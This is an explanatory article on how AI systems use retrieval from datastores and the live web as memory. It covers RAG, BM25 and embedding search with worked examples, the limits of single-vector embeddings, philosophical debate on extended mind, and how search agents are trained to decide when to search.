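# The internet as a memory for AI systems: how web-scale retrieval works, what it gains and what it risks

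## What it means for an AI system to use the web as memory

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any given text with likely words. Chatbots and AI assistants run on such models. To answer factual questions, they draw on what the model retained from training and on text that the system looks up when the question arrives. The largest body of text a system can search is the public web, which nobody owns as a whole and which changes all the time. Whether the web can serve an AI system as a memory, roughly as a notebook serves a forgetful person, depends on how well the system finds and reads pages and on the people who write, change and remove them.

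### Weights, context window and outside store

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Facts get into the weights as a by-product. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which correctly fills in "pound" as the missing word in a sentence about the currency of the United Kingdom. Researchers call this kind of knowledge parametric memory, because the weights are the model's parameters. It is quick to use and needs no other equipment. But Guu and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which facts a network holds or where they are, and that storing more facts requires a larger network. To replace the name of one head of state, a developer has to retrain the model, edit its weights or patch its behaviour with further training. Zhou, Chai and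 colleagues (2026) warn in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that any of these can disturb the model's other abilities.

The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time, including the user's question, the conversation so far and any pasted documents. Engineers measure it in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A model can use a fact in its context window even if its weights don't contain it. Zhou and colleagues describe the window's growth from about 2,000 tokens to more than 100,000, but add that models make poorer use of material in the middle of a long input. A new session also starts without the earlier text, unless something outside the model has kept a record of it.

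An outside store is text kept on a disk or server apart from the model. The model can use this text only after software finds a relevant piece and copies it into the context window, a step called retrieval. The store may be a datastore, a fixed collection of text prepared for this purpose, or the current web, which a system reaches through a search engine or by opening pages (live web search). In both cases, the system uses an index, a data structure that lets it find matching text without reading the whole store.

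Zhou and colleagues, following the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, compare the effect of external memory to that of a shopping list. The list replaces a hard task, recalling the items, with an easier one, recognising them, without enlarging the shopper's memory. Similarly, a model with the right page in its context window only has to pick out the fact rather than produce it from its weights. The model still uses its weights to interpret the page, so a good external memory cannot make up for a model that reads badly.

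### One question, three systems

Suppose someone asks who won last week's election for mayor in a middling town.

A model without search has only its weights, and its training ended months ago. If a user asks who the mayor of a town is, the weights may hold the previous mayor's name or nothing about the town. A well-trained model replies that it cannot know, but a worse one confidently names the old mayor, because the name was correct when training ended and nothing in the weights shows that it has changed.

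Now suppose the model has a datastore, such as the local newspaper's archive up to last spring. The system turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. It compares this embedding with those of the archived passages and copies the closest few passages into the context window. These passages are about the previous election, so the answer is still wrong, but it now comes with a dated article that might alert an attentive reader that the answer is out of date. If the archive's owner adds last week's issues, the same model can answer correctly with no further training.

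Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, tested how a model's answers change when its index is replaced. They made one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, and listed 82 world leaders who had changed between the two dates. They then asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index in turn. With the 2016 index, the model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2018 index, it correctly named 68% of the 2018 leaders and 12% of the 2016 leaders. The 12% figure is probably higher than the 4% because a page from 2018 can still mention a former president, while a page from 2016 can hardly name a future one. The list is short, and about three answers in ten were wrong even with the matching index, but the gap is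 so wide that the index must have supplied most of the correct names.

An answer that comes with a source may still come partly from the model's weights. On a standard set of questions, the same system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases in which none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. When Lewis and colleagues had it write a quiz clue about Hemingway, it used a retrieved passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises* and could then finish the title without relying on any particular passage.

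With live web search, the system sends a query to a search engine and opens the county's results page or a report in the local paper. This is the only one of the three arrangements that can answer the question without someone first updating something by hand. The search may also return a partial count from election night, a candidate's premature claim of victory, or the result from a town of the same name in another state. The system has to distinguish these from the correct result within seconds, even though its weights contain almost no information about the town.

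### Five properties of a usable memory

The election example suggests what a store needs if a system is to rely on it as a memory. Five properties cover most of it, each with a simple test:

- Coverage: the store contains the answer.
- Findability: starting from the question alone, the system can locate the passage that contains the answer.
- Persistence: a passage that was there yesterday is there today, with the same wording.
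- Integrity: what the passage states is right often enough for the system to act on it without a second check.
- Controlled writing: only people whom the system's operator or user has reason to trust can add to the store or alter it.

The table compares the weights, the datastore and the live web on these properties. Its entries are untested first impressions, and the evidence may contradict some of them.

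| | Weights | Fixed datastore | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Broad, up to the end of training | Whatever the owner chose, up to the date of the copy | Widest, and includes last week |
| Findability | No search needed, but no list of contents either | Good if the index is good | Depends on a search engine's ranking |
| Persistence | High until the next training run | High until the owner replaces the copy | Low: pages change and vanish |
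| Integrity | Mixed, and errors have no visible source | As good as the owner's selection | Varies from page to page |
| Controlled writing | Developer only, at high cost | Owner only, at low cost | Almost anyone |

The last row makes the weights and the datastore look a little better than they are. Much of the text used to train models comes from the web, so anyone who publishes a page may slightly and indirectly influence the weights too. A copy of Wikipedia contains whatever volunteers and vandals had written by the day it was made, and Lewis and colleagues concede that no outside source of knowledge will ever be entirely factual. They also see an advantage in a datastore that people can read and write to, because an editor can update the system by editing text. That is true when the datastore has an owner, but on the open web, people unknown to the system's operator can write to it just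 as easily.

### When an outside record counts as memory

Philosophers were asking what makes an outside record part of someone's memory long before language models could search. The best-known answer comes from *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook entry guides his action just as the stored memory guides Inga's.

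Four features of Otto's case support this verdict. He consults the notebook whenever it is relevant and rarely acts without it. He can get the information easily. He automatically endorses what he finds there. He also consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers regard the first three as crucial but doubt whether belief requires the fourth, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with memory. They write that the internet is "likely to fail on multiple counts" unless the user is unusually dependent on computers, skilled with them and trusting. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark later left out past endorsement and used three criteria. He judged that mobile access to Google fails on trust and that a book in one's home library does not qualify either.

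An AI system with live search meets the condition of easy access, at least for pages that a search engine can find. Whether it meets the condition of constant use depends on its design. Clark and Chalmers remark that a person who often answers "I don't know" without opening the notebook has a weaker claim to the beliefs in it, and much the same is true of a model that often answers from its weights without searching. The system does not meet the condition of past endorsement, because strangers wrote the pages.

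Automatic endorsement is the difficult condition. It describes how the owner of a record treats it, not whether the record deserves that treatment. A model that repeated whatever page it opened would fully satisfy the condition and would be dangerous. A model that compares pages with one another and with its own weights is a better system, but by this standard it uses the web less as a memory and more as a library. Otto's trust in his notebook is reasonable largely because he wrote it himself. The fourth condition may well be optional for belief, but it matters here because it gives Otto a reason to trust the notebook without checking. For the web, that reason would have to come from integrity and controlled writing, the two properties it seems at first to lack most.

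The possibility of a false page does not by itself disqualify the web as memory. Clark and Chalmers answer a similar worry, that someone might steal Otto's notebook, by noting that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, yet nobody denies her beliefs for that reason. It matters more how often the web is wrong and how easily an outsider can make it wrong. Clark and Chalmers also ask whether Otto believes a false entry that someone else slipped into his notebook, but they decline to give a general answer.

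The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the whole argument. According to Clark, they object that marks on paper have meaning only by convention while brain states have meaning of their own, and that looking in a notebook has too little in common with biological recall for one science to cover both. Clark replies that one account of how a system stores and retrieves information can cover processes that work very differently. Engineers can leave this dispute open. Zhou and colleagues take from Clark and Chalmers only the point that the boundary between an AI agent and its environment is a design choice that affects performance.

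AI researchers use "memory" in narrower and wider senses. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent's memory as records that the agent forms from its own experience, revises over time, and retrieves when needed. Retrieval from an outside source has traditionally involved only the last of these steps, although they concede that the boundary between such retrieval and agent memory has blurred. In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count outside indexes and text records as memory, along with the model's weights. In the narrower sense, the web is a memory whose records are formed and revised almost entirely by people rather than by the agent.

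### From a Wikipedia copy to search agents

Earlier question-answering programs had already attached a searchable text collection to a neural network, usually with search rules that did not learn. REALM, in 2020, added a retriever that learns together with the language model during its basic training. The program hides a name or a date in a sentence, fetches passages from Wikipedia and tries to fill the gap. A passage that makes the right word more probable than the retriever's choices do on average gains in score, and an unhelpful passage loses. In symbols, with x for the question, y for the answer and z for a passage:

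p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) · p(z | x), summed over the passages z

The probability of an answer is thus an average over passages, weighted by how relevant the retriever rates each one. In practice, the program sums over only the few highest-rated passages.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), introduced by Lewis and colleagues the same year, extended the method to models that write free text instead of copying a phrase from a passage. Their store held 21 million passages of 100 words each. With it, a writing model with 400 million parameters correctly answered 44.5% of a standard set of questions, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion parameters and no store.

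RETRO, the system in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), expanded the retrieval store from one encyclopedia to trillions of tokens. According to *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), RETRO showed that a model with a large datastore can match models with more parameters. Later proposals for small models that look up facts build on this result.

*WebGPT* (2021), from OpenAI, replaced the fixed store with the live web. According to *Can Current Task-oriented Dialogue Models Automate Real-world Scenarios in the Wild?* (2022), OpenAI trained GPT-3 to use a text-only browser, in which it could send a query, click a link, scroll, search within a page and quote a passage. The quotations stayed in the prompt, and the model composed its answer from several of them. The model could now find current information, but OpenAI, unlike RAG's developers, could not know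 in advance every passage its model might read.

Today's search agents also let the model itself govern when, how and what to retrieve, as Hu and colleagues put it. The model can use the results of one search to write the next query before it answers.

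## How one page is found among billions

A search agent can only read a page that some program has already copied, stored and ranked above nearly everything else. This takes six steps: crawling, removing duplicates, cutting pages into passages, indexing, a fast first search, and a slower reordering of its results. Search companies publish little about how they do this, so most of the figures here come from two research datastores. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) describes MassiveDS, which holds 1.44 trillion tokens. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes the smaller CompactDS, which holds 380 billion words.

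### From web pages to passages

A crawler is a program that starts with a list of addresses, downloads those pages and follows their links to download more. It saves a dated copy of each page. It misses pages that nothing links to, pages behind a login and pages whose owners block it, and it has no record of what a page contained between visits. Few research groups run their own crawlers. Shao and colleagues took most of their text from five snapshots (2019 to 2023) of Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages.

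Builders often discard much of the text a crawler collects. Lyu and colleagues cut their Common Crawl text from 894 billion words to 172 billion, partly with a classifier that scores text for educational value. That is sensible for a store that has to help with exam questions, but the classifier would probably give a low score to a county's table of election results.

The next step is to remove duplicates. Hundreds of sites may carry the same news agency story, and the copies would crowd other material out of the model's context window. Shao and colleagues list every run of 13 consecutive words in each of two texts, then divide the number of runs that both contain by the number that at least one contains. If the result is 0.8 or more, they drop one of the texts. They compare only the 1,000 best passages for each question, because removing duplicates from the whole store would have needed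 1.5 terabytes of working memory and 933 processor-hours even with a simpler method.

The rule can also delete corrections. A 256-word passage has 244 runs of 13 words, and correcting one word in the middle, such as a name, changes 13 of them. The original and corrected passages therefore share 231 of the 257 different runs between them, or 0.90, and count as duplicates. The system keeps the one that matches the query better, which may well be the uncorrected passage.

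Both teams cut their texts into passages of up to 256 words. In CompactDS, 639 million documents became 1.9 billion passages, about three each. The cuts fall at a fixed length regardless of content, so one passage may name the winner of an election while the next gives the town and the date. Shao and colleagues also removed passages of fewer than 13 words, because their search otherwise tended to return fragments that repeated the question's wording without helping to answer it.

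### How large the index is

For embedding search, the index holds one embedding, also called a vector, for each passage. Its size for MassiveDS is easy to estimate. English text has roughly four tokens to every three words, so a 256-word passage has about 340 tokens, and 1.44 trillion tokens make about 4.2 billion passages. Shao and colleagues used an embedding model called Contriever. Lyu and colleagues used it too, and give the length of its vectors as 768 numbers. At two bytes per number:

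4.2 billion passages × 768 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 6.5 terabytes

This figure is only a calculation. Lyu and colleagues report that the actual MassiveDS vectors take up 12.4 terabytes, which is consistent with four bytes per number, for which the same calculation gives 13 terabytes. At either size, the index fits on a few ordinary disks but not in the working memory of an ordinary server, and a fast search needs working memory.

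### Matching words

The older way to search is to match words. The index lists, for every word, the passages that contain it, so the program only has to look up the words in the query. The standard scoring rule, BM25, dates from the 1990s:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f · (k + 1) / (f + k · (1 − b + b · |d| / L)), summed over the words t of the query q

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times the word t occurs in document d, |d| is the length of the document, L is the average document length, N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain t. The settings k and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. The fraction grows with each repetition of t, but by less each time, and it keeps long documents from ranking higher merely because they contain more words.

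Take three documents of six words each, so that the length correction drops out:

- A: Okafor elected Millbrook mayor on Tuesday
- B: Millbrook mayor opens new Millbrook library
- C: Form MB-417 registers Millbrook postal voters

The query is "Millbrook mayor elected". "Millbrook" occurs in all three documents, so its weight is only 0.13. "Mayor" occurs in two and has a weight of 0.47, while "elected" occurs in one and has a weight of 0.98. Document A contains each word once and scores 0.13 + 0.47 + 0.98 = 1.58. Document B contains "mayor" once and "Millbrook" twice. The repetition multiplies the weight of "Millbrook" by 1.375 rather than 2, and the document scores 0.65. Document C contains only "Millbrook", once, and scores 0.13.

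### Matching meanings

Embedding search scores a passage by the dot product of its vector and the query's vector, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + q₇₆₈d₇₆₈

The numbers in a real embedding have no readable meaning, but suppose an embedding had only three numbers, which stood for elections, public office and buildings. Document A might then have the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), document B (0, 0.6, 0.8) and document C (0.96, 0.28, 0).

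Suppose a user searches for "new head of local government", which an embedding model might place at (0.28, 0.96, 0). The dot product of this vector with A's is 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.8 ≈ 0.94. BM25 gives A a score of zero because A shares no words with the query, and it ranks the library opening first because that document contains the word "new".

The code "MB-417" causes the opposite failure. BM25 finds the form at once, but an embedding model whose training data didn't include the code still has to assign it a vector. It might place the code near buildings, say at (0, 0.28, 0.96), because the code looks like a room number.

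| Query | BM25: A / B / C | Dot product: A / B / C | Right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millbrook mayor elected | 1.58 / 0.65 / 0.13 | 1.00 / 0.48 / 0.80 | A |
| new head of local government | 0 / 0.98 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.58 / 0.54 | A |
| MB-417 | 0 / 0 / 0.98 | 0.22 / 0.94 / 0.08 | C |

The BM25 scores are calculated from the formula, but the vectors are invented. BM25 gives a passage a score of zero when none of its words match the query. An embedding search always returns something, because every passage has some dot product with every query, and the closest passage in the store may be about something else.

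### Trading accuracy for speed

To find the best passages with certainty, a program has to compute the dot product with every vector in the store, about 4.2 billion for MassiveDS. Shao and colleagues did this by splitting the store into parts, searching the parts in parallel and merging the results. This misses none of the best passages, because a passage among the best overall must also be among the best in its own part. But Lyu and colleagues note that such a search takes minutes per question unless the machines have more than 12 terabytes of working memory.

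Approximate nearest-neighbour search is not guaranteed to find the vectors closest to the query. The version in CompactDS sorts the vectors into clusters beforehand and searches only the clusters closest to the query. It also compresses each vector by cutting it into short pieces and replacing every piece with a reference to the most similar entry in a small catalogue. By the arithmetic above, the full vectors for 1.9 billion passages take up 5.8 terabytes at four bytes per number. The compressed index takes up 456 gigabytes, and a single machine can search it in under a second. The search can miss a good passage because it lies in a skipped cluster or because compression has made its position less accurate.

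The resulting loss of accuracy is only partly known. Lyu and colleagues measured how well a language model with 8 billion parameters answered five sets of exam questions using the fast search, but not how many of the truly closest passages the search found. When they compressed the index almost four times further, to 125 gigabytes, the average score fell from 55.1% to 54.1%. They also rescored the fast search's 1,000 candidates with uncompressed vectors from the same embedding model. This changed the average from 53.8% to 53.6%, so the compression seems to do little harm. Rescoring can't recover passages from clusters the search skipped, though, and the loss from skipping them remains unmeasured.

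### Reranking

The 55.1% comes from rescoring the candidates with a larger embedding model, whose vectors are too long to keep in memory for the whole store. A reranker takes rescoring further, using a slower, more accurate model. It processes the query and a passage together, so it can detect that the passage is about a different Millbrook, whereas an embedding model has to encode the passage before the query is known. Because a reranker must process every pair afresh, it receives only a few hundred candidates and passes on a handful.

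Shao and colleagues used a small reranker to choose 3 passages out of 500, which improved answers on two sets of factual questions. Lyu and colleagues had the language model itself rate how helpful each passage was. The average score rose from 55.1% to 56.0%, but the score on competition mathematics fell from 55.9% to 53.0%. They suspect the rating prompt needs adapting to each kind of task.

Both teams also tested a reranker that was given the correct answer. On three of their exam sets, Lyu and colleagues averaged 55.0% without retrieval, 63.0% with their best real systems and 71.2% when this reranker picked 3 passages out of 100. The last figure is somewhat inflated, because a reranker with the answer can also pick passages that just happen to push the model towards it. Still, the fast search probably often returns useful passages that the later steps rank too low.

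### What one vector cannot represent

A reranker can only reorder what the first search returns, so it matters whether there are passages that embedding search can't return at all. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that there are limits of this kind. Suppose that a store has n documents and that users may want any set of k of them. Suppose also that each wanted document has to score at least 2γ higher than each unwanted one, so that a little noise doesn't upset the ranking. Then d, the number of dimensions (the numbers in each vector), has to be large enough that

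C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of n. The proof uses a packing argument. Every set of documents needs a query vector of its own, and the query vectors for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart. One can therefore draw a ball of radius γ around each query vector without any overlap, and only so many such balls fit into a larger ball of radius 1 + γ.

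With γ = 0.1 and ten billion documents, the formula gives a minimum of 19 dimensions for pairs, 809 for sets of 100 and 7,137 for sets of 1,000. According to Weller and colleagues, web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models have about 4,096. The minimum is therefore not an obstacle for questions that one or two pages can answer, but it becomes one when users may ask for any large set of documents, for instance through queries with many conditions joined by "and" and "or".

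The formula gives a minimum, and real vectors need more dimensions. Weller and colleagues let an optimiser adjust the vectors freely to fit the test, which no real embedding model can do. Even so, covering every pair among 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, where the formula gives 4. Extrapolating from small experiments like this one, they estimate that 4,096 dimensions stop being enough for all pairs at about 250 million documents.

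Their test set, LIMIT, puts the problem in plain English. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing nearly 50 things that an invented person likes (a shortened example is "Jon likes apples and quokkas"), and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each query has two right answers, drawn from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover almost every possible pair of them. The best embedding models of 2025 struggled to reach a recall@100 of 20%, meaning that 20% of the right documents appear in the first 100 results. Even when the models searched only those 46 documents, none reliably found both right ones in its first 20 results. BM25 came close to a perfect score.

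LIMIT suits BM25 because each query repeats a word from the right documents, and because Weller and colleagues checked their list of likes against BM25's failures when they cleaned it. They also made a version of the small set with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". On that version, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while one leading embedding model's score fell by 38.9%.

Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, dispute the explanation. They point out that five dimensions are enough for a store of any size if each query has only two right documents. Suppose the documents are numbered, document j has the vector (1, j, j², j³, j⁴), and the query for documents a and b has the coefficients of the polynomial −(x − a)²(x − b)² as its vector. The dot product is then 0 for a and b and negative for every other document.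 However, this construction requires high precision. With 46 documents and every vector scaled to length 1, some of the gaps in score are smaller than a trillionth, whereas the figures for γ = 0.1 assume a gap of 0.2.

The two teams disagree less than they seem to. Weller and colleagues also found that 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents when the optimiser could choose the vectors, and they concede that real models must have other weaknesses. So models with thousands of dimensions can't be failing on LIMIT for lack of them. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar examples, saw recall@10 rise from near zero to 2.8% at most, and concluded that unfamiliar material was not the cause of the failure. S and colleagues raised it from about 1% to about 40%. They had split the LIMIT data itself at random for training and testing, while Weller and colleagues had trained on likes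 that don't occur in the test, which may explain much of the difference. However, the recall@100 of S and colleagues' retrained model dropped by more than 40% on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web search questions.

A multi-vector model largely avoids the problem. It stores a vector for every token rather than one for the whole passage, finds the best match in the passage for each token of the query, and adds up the scores of these matches. S and colleagues retrained such a model on LIMIT and raised its recall@10 from 40% to 98%, while losing only about 1% on MS MARCO. Without compression, though, a passage of 340 tokens would need 340 vectors instead of one.

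Two mathematical papers from 2026 support the multi-vector approach. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of dimensions that single vectors need to imitate multi-vector scores. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs a family of search tasks for which the number of dimensions needed grows exponentially with the size of the task. S and colleagues argue that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough when a query has k right documents, so the queries in these tasks must have enormous numbers of right answers. The proof therefore has little bearing on questions with only one right answer, such as who is mayor.

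Another finding by S and colleagues may matter more for a memory as large as the web. Adding pages to a collection can make a given page harder to find. When the researchers added a million passages from MS MARCO to SciFact, a small collection of scientific texts, recall@10 for single-vector search dropped by roughly 20%. The right passages were all still there, but more irrelevant ones happened to score higher.

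Weller and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model from Google, all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries of the small set in a single prompt. It answered every query correctly, while the best embedding model found less than 60% of the relevant documents in its top two results (recall@2). No model can read billions of pages for each question, so developers need a first search that misses as few relevant pages as possible. According to VentureBeat, the researchers advise developers to combine embedding search with other methods, so that one method can find pages another misses.

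### One's own index or a search engine

A developer can build such an index or pay a search company for access to a much larger one. Lyu and colleagues compared the two. They sent their exam questions to Google's search interface, downloaded the ten results for each, and gave the best parts to the same language model they had used with CompactDS. The average score was 48.3% without retrieval, 51.3% with Google and 55.1% with CompactDS.

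The comparison with Google favours CompactDS in several ways. The model received ten passages from CompactDS but only three, though longer, from Google. Many of Google's results would not load or required visitors to prove they were human. To keep the exam questions out of the results, the team also removed any paragraph from Google's pages that shared 13 consecutive words with the question, a stricter rule than it applied to its own store. Without that rule, Google's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard set of multiple-choice questions, rises from 42.8% to 46.4%, still well below the 53.1% for CompactDS. With a stronger language model, the two sources scored about the same on the two question sets the team tried. A carefully chosen store on one machine can evidently compete with Google on textbook knowledge, but none of these exams tests knowledge of recent events.

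The owner of an index can run the same query a year later and get the same passages, or look up the scores to see why one passage came first. A search company doesn't disclose its full ranking rules and can change them at any time. Lyu and colleagues found the results unstable even for research purposes. If a system built on a company's search engine starts giving worse answers, its developer can't easily tell whether the pages have changed or only their order.

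A search engine such as Google reaches documents that public crawls lack. Lyu and colleagues mention lecture notes and solutions to problem sets, which often exist only as PDFs. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 29.9% without retrieval and 34.6% with only the PDFs from Google's results. Adding ordinary web pages lowered the score to 31.9%.

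## How a model decides to search and uses what it reads

Once a system has found some passages, it has to turn them into an answer. The RAG system that Lewis and colleagues built uses REALM's weighted average to rate each answer y to a question x:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the few highest-rated pages z

Suppose the question is who the mayor of Millbrook is, and the retriever returns two pages. It gives a news report a probability of 0.7 and an old council page a probability of 0.3. With the news report in its context window, the model would answer "Okafor" with a probability of 0.9. With the council page, it would do so with a probability of 0.2. The probability of "Okafor" is then:

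0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69

If the retriever had rated the pages the other way round, the probability of the right answer would be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, even though the model would use each page just as well as before.

As in REALM, the same sum trains the retriever. If "Okafor" is correct, training increases the news report's weight, because the report contributes 0.63 of the 0.69, or 91%, but the retriever gave it only 70%. Lewis and colleagues trained only the part of the retriever that encodes the question. Training the part that encodes passages as well would have required repeatedly rebuilding the index.

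The formula assumes that a single page supports the whole answer. Lewis and colleagues also built a version that averages over the pages separately for each token, so that different pages can supply different parts. Suppose an answer has two tokens. One page makes the first token 90% likely and the second 10% likely, and an equally weighted page does the reverse. The first version gives the answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while the second gives it (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1)² = 0.25. The second version was better at writing quiz clues, which often combine two facts, but did no better than the first on ordinary questions.

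Most later systems place all the retrieved pages in the context window together, as *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) describes. The model can then compare the pages, but it no longer computes an explicit weight for each one.

### The search agent's loop

Both methods search once, usually with the user's question as the query. That often fails when the answer depends on a fact the user doesn't know. If someone asks where the new mayor of Millbrook went to school, the page about her schooling may predate the election and not mention Millbrook. The system has to find her name before it can search for her school.

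A search agent searches repeatedly. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each turn into reasoning, an action and an observation. The action is usually either a search, which returns a ranked list of addresses with short snippets, or a visit, which opens a page and extracts or summarises the relevant part.

For the question about the mayor, the loop might go like this:

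- The model judges that its weights can't contain the result of a recent election, so it has to search.
- It writes the query "Millbrook mayor election result".
- From the snippets, it chooses the county's results page and a local news report, and passes over a Millbrook in another state.
- It opens both pages, keeps the lines with the final count and discards the menus and advertisements.
- It now has the name Okafor and searches again, this time for her biography.
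- It finds the school, judges that it has enough evidence, and answers.

The model searches by writing text. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the prompt tells the model to put each query between two markers. When a program outside the model detects the closing marker, it sends the query to a search engine and inserts the results into the text. The model then continues writing from there. The loop ends when the model writes an answer between another pair of markers or reaches the maximum number of actions. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a sentence telling it to think again.

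### Training by results

Jin and colleagues trained this loop by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer exactly, and 0 otherwise. GRPO, one of their two training methods, compares several attempts at the same question. If two attempts out of five are right, the average reward is 0.4. The right attempts are 0.6 above the average, so training makes everything the model wrote in them more probable, including the queries. The wrong attempts are 0.4 below the average and become less probable. *ReSearch* (2025) takes a similar approach. Neither project needed people to write example searches for the model to imitate.

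The record of an attempt also contains the retrieved passages, which the model didn't write. Jin and colleagues left these out of the update, so that training would adjust how the model searches and reasons but not how likely it is to produce the wording of Wikipedia. Leaving them out raised the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters on seven sets of questions from 34.3% to 43.1%.

The same model scored 18.1% without retrieval and 30.4% with a single search. Reinforcement learning without search brought it to 27.6%, so much of the gain came from combining the training with search. A model with 3 billion parameters gained less, rising from 27.0% with a single search to 33.6% at best. On MuSiQue, whose questions each require several linked facts, even the larger model reached only 19.6%. The scoring is somewhat strict, because a correct answer in different words counts as wrong.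 The experiments also used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains far less junk and contradiction than the live web.

A single reward at the end reveals little about which search helped. According to *AutoSearch* (2026), several successors therefore reward individual steps as well. One of them, StepSearch, rewards searches that bring in new information and penalises repetition.

### Searching too much and too little

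Search-R1's reward also doesn't penalize searching, although every lookup takes time and costs money. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent with a reward only for its answers. By step 50, the agent searched in almost every attempt, even when it could have answered from its weights. The share of searches it made after it already had enough evidence rose to about half.

Tang and colleagues tried to reduce unnecessary searches by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each search, but the agent also gave up searches it needed. Its accuracy fell below that of the agent without a penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250. A fixed rule also becomes outdated as the model learns. The share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

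Their own method makes the penalty depend on the question. During training, the agent attempts each question several times with search and several times without. If enough of the attempts without search succeed, every search on that question costs something. If only attempts with search succeed, the penalty is:

α · max(0, N − N_min)

Here N is the number of searches in an attempt, N_min is the smallest number in any correct attempt, and α sets the size of the penalty. If N_min is two, a correct attempt that used five searches is penalized for the extra three. The penalty applies only to attempts with a fully correct answer, and only after the agent has learned to search without it. On seven question sets, the resulting 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 48.7% with 0.97 searches per question, while Search-R1 averaged 42.9% with 1.25.

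Missed searches do more harm than needless ones, because they can lead to a wrong answer rather than just a slow one. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both in two trained agents, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, on four sets of multi-step questions. For every step with a search, they had the agent answer the same sub-question without searching. For every step without one, they checked whether what the agent wrote was correct.

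| | Search-R1 | R1-Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Search steps the model could have answered without searching | 27.7% | 20.2% |
| Steps without a search that contained an error | 34.0% | 63% |

Both rows reflect more than bad judgement. The researchers knew which unaided answers were right, but the model did not, and a search that confirms a correct guess has some value. An error in a step without a search may also come from faulty reasoning that no web page would have corrected. Still, the agent is evidently poor at judging what it knows, since it searches needlessly in a fifth of its search steps and is wrong in nearly two thirds of the steps where it doesn't search.

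Wu and colleagues tried to improve this judgement by rewarding a correct answer only if the model had written its search queries with confidence, measured by the probability of the least likely token. In a smaller model, errors in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, while needless searches hardly changed. *HiPRAG* (2025) reports a much larger improvement from having another language model check each step during training. Needless searches fell from over 27% to 2.3%, but missed searches remained at 29% even in the best case. In a comparison by Tang and colleagues, HiPRAG was slightly more accurate than their own method but made 2.19 searches per question, the most of any system tested, so a low rate of needless searches evidently doesn't guarantee few searches overall.

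An agent can also search but stop too early. For example, it may mistake a partial count from election night for the final result and give that as its answer. The program in Search-R1 accepts such an answer without checking it. Even on questions where Search-R1 searched four times, Wu and colleagues found errors in 48.7% of the steps it took without searching.

The opposite mistake is to keep searching for an answer that doesn't exist. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable. Some are about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some contain a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some are ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share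 of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

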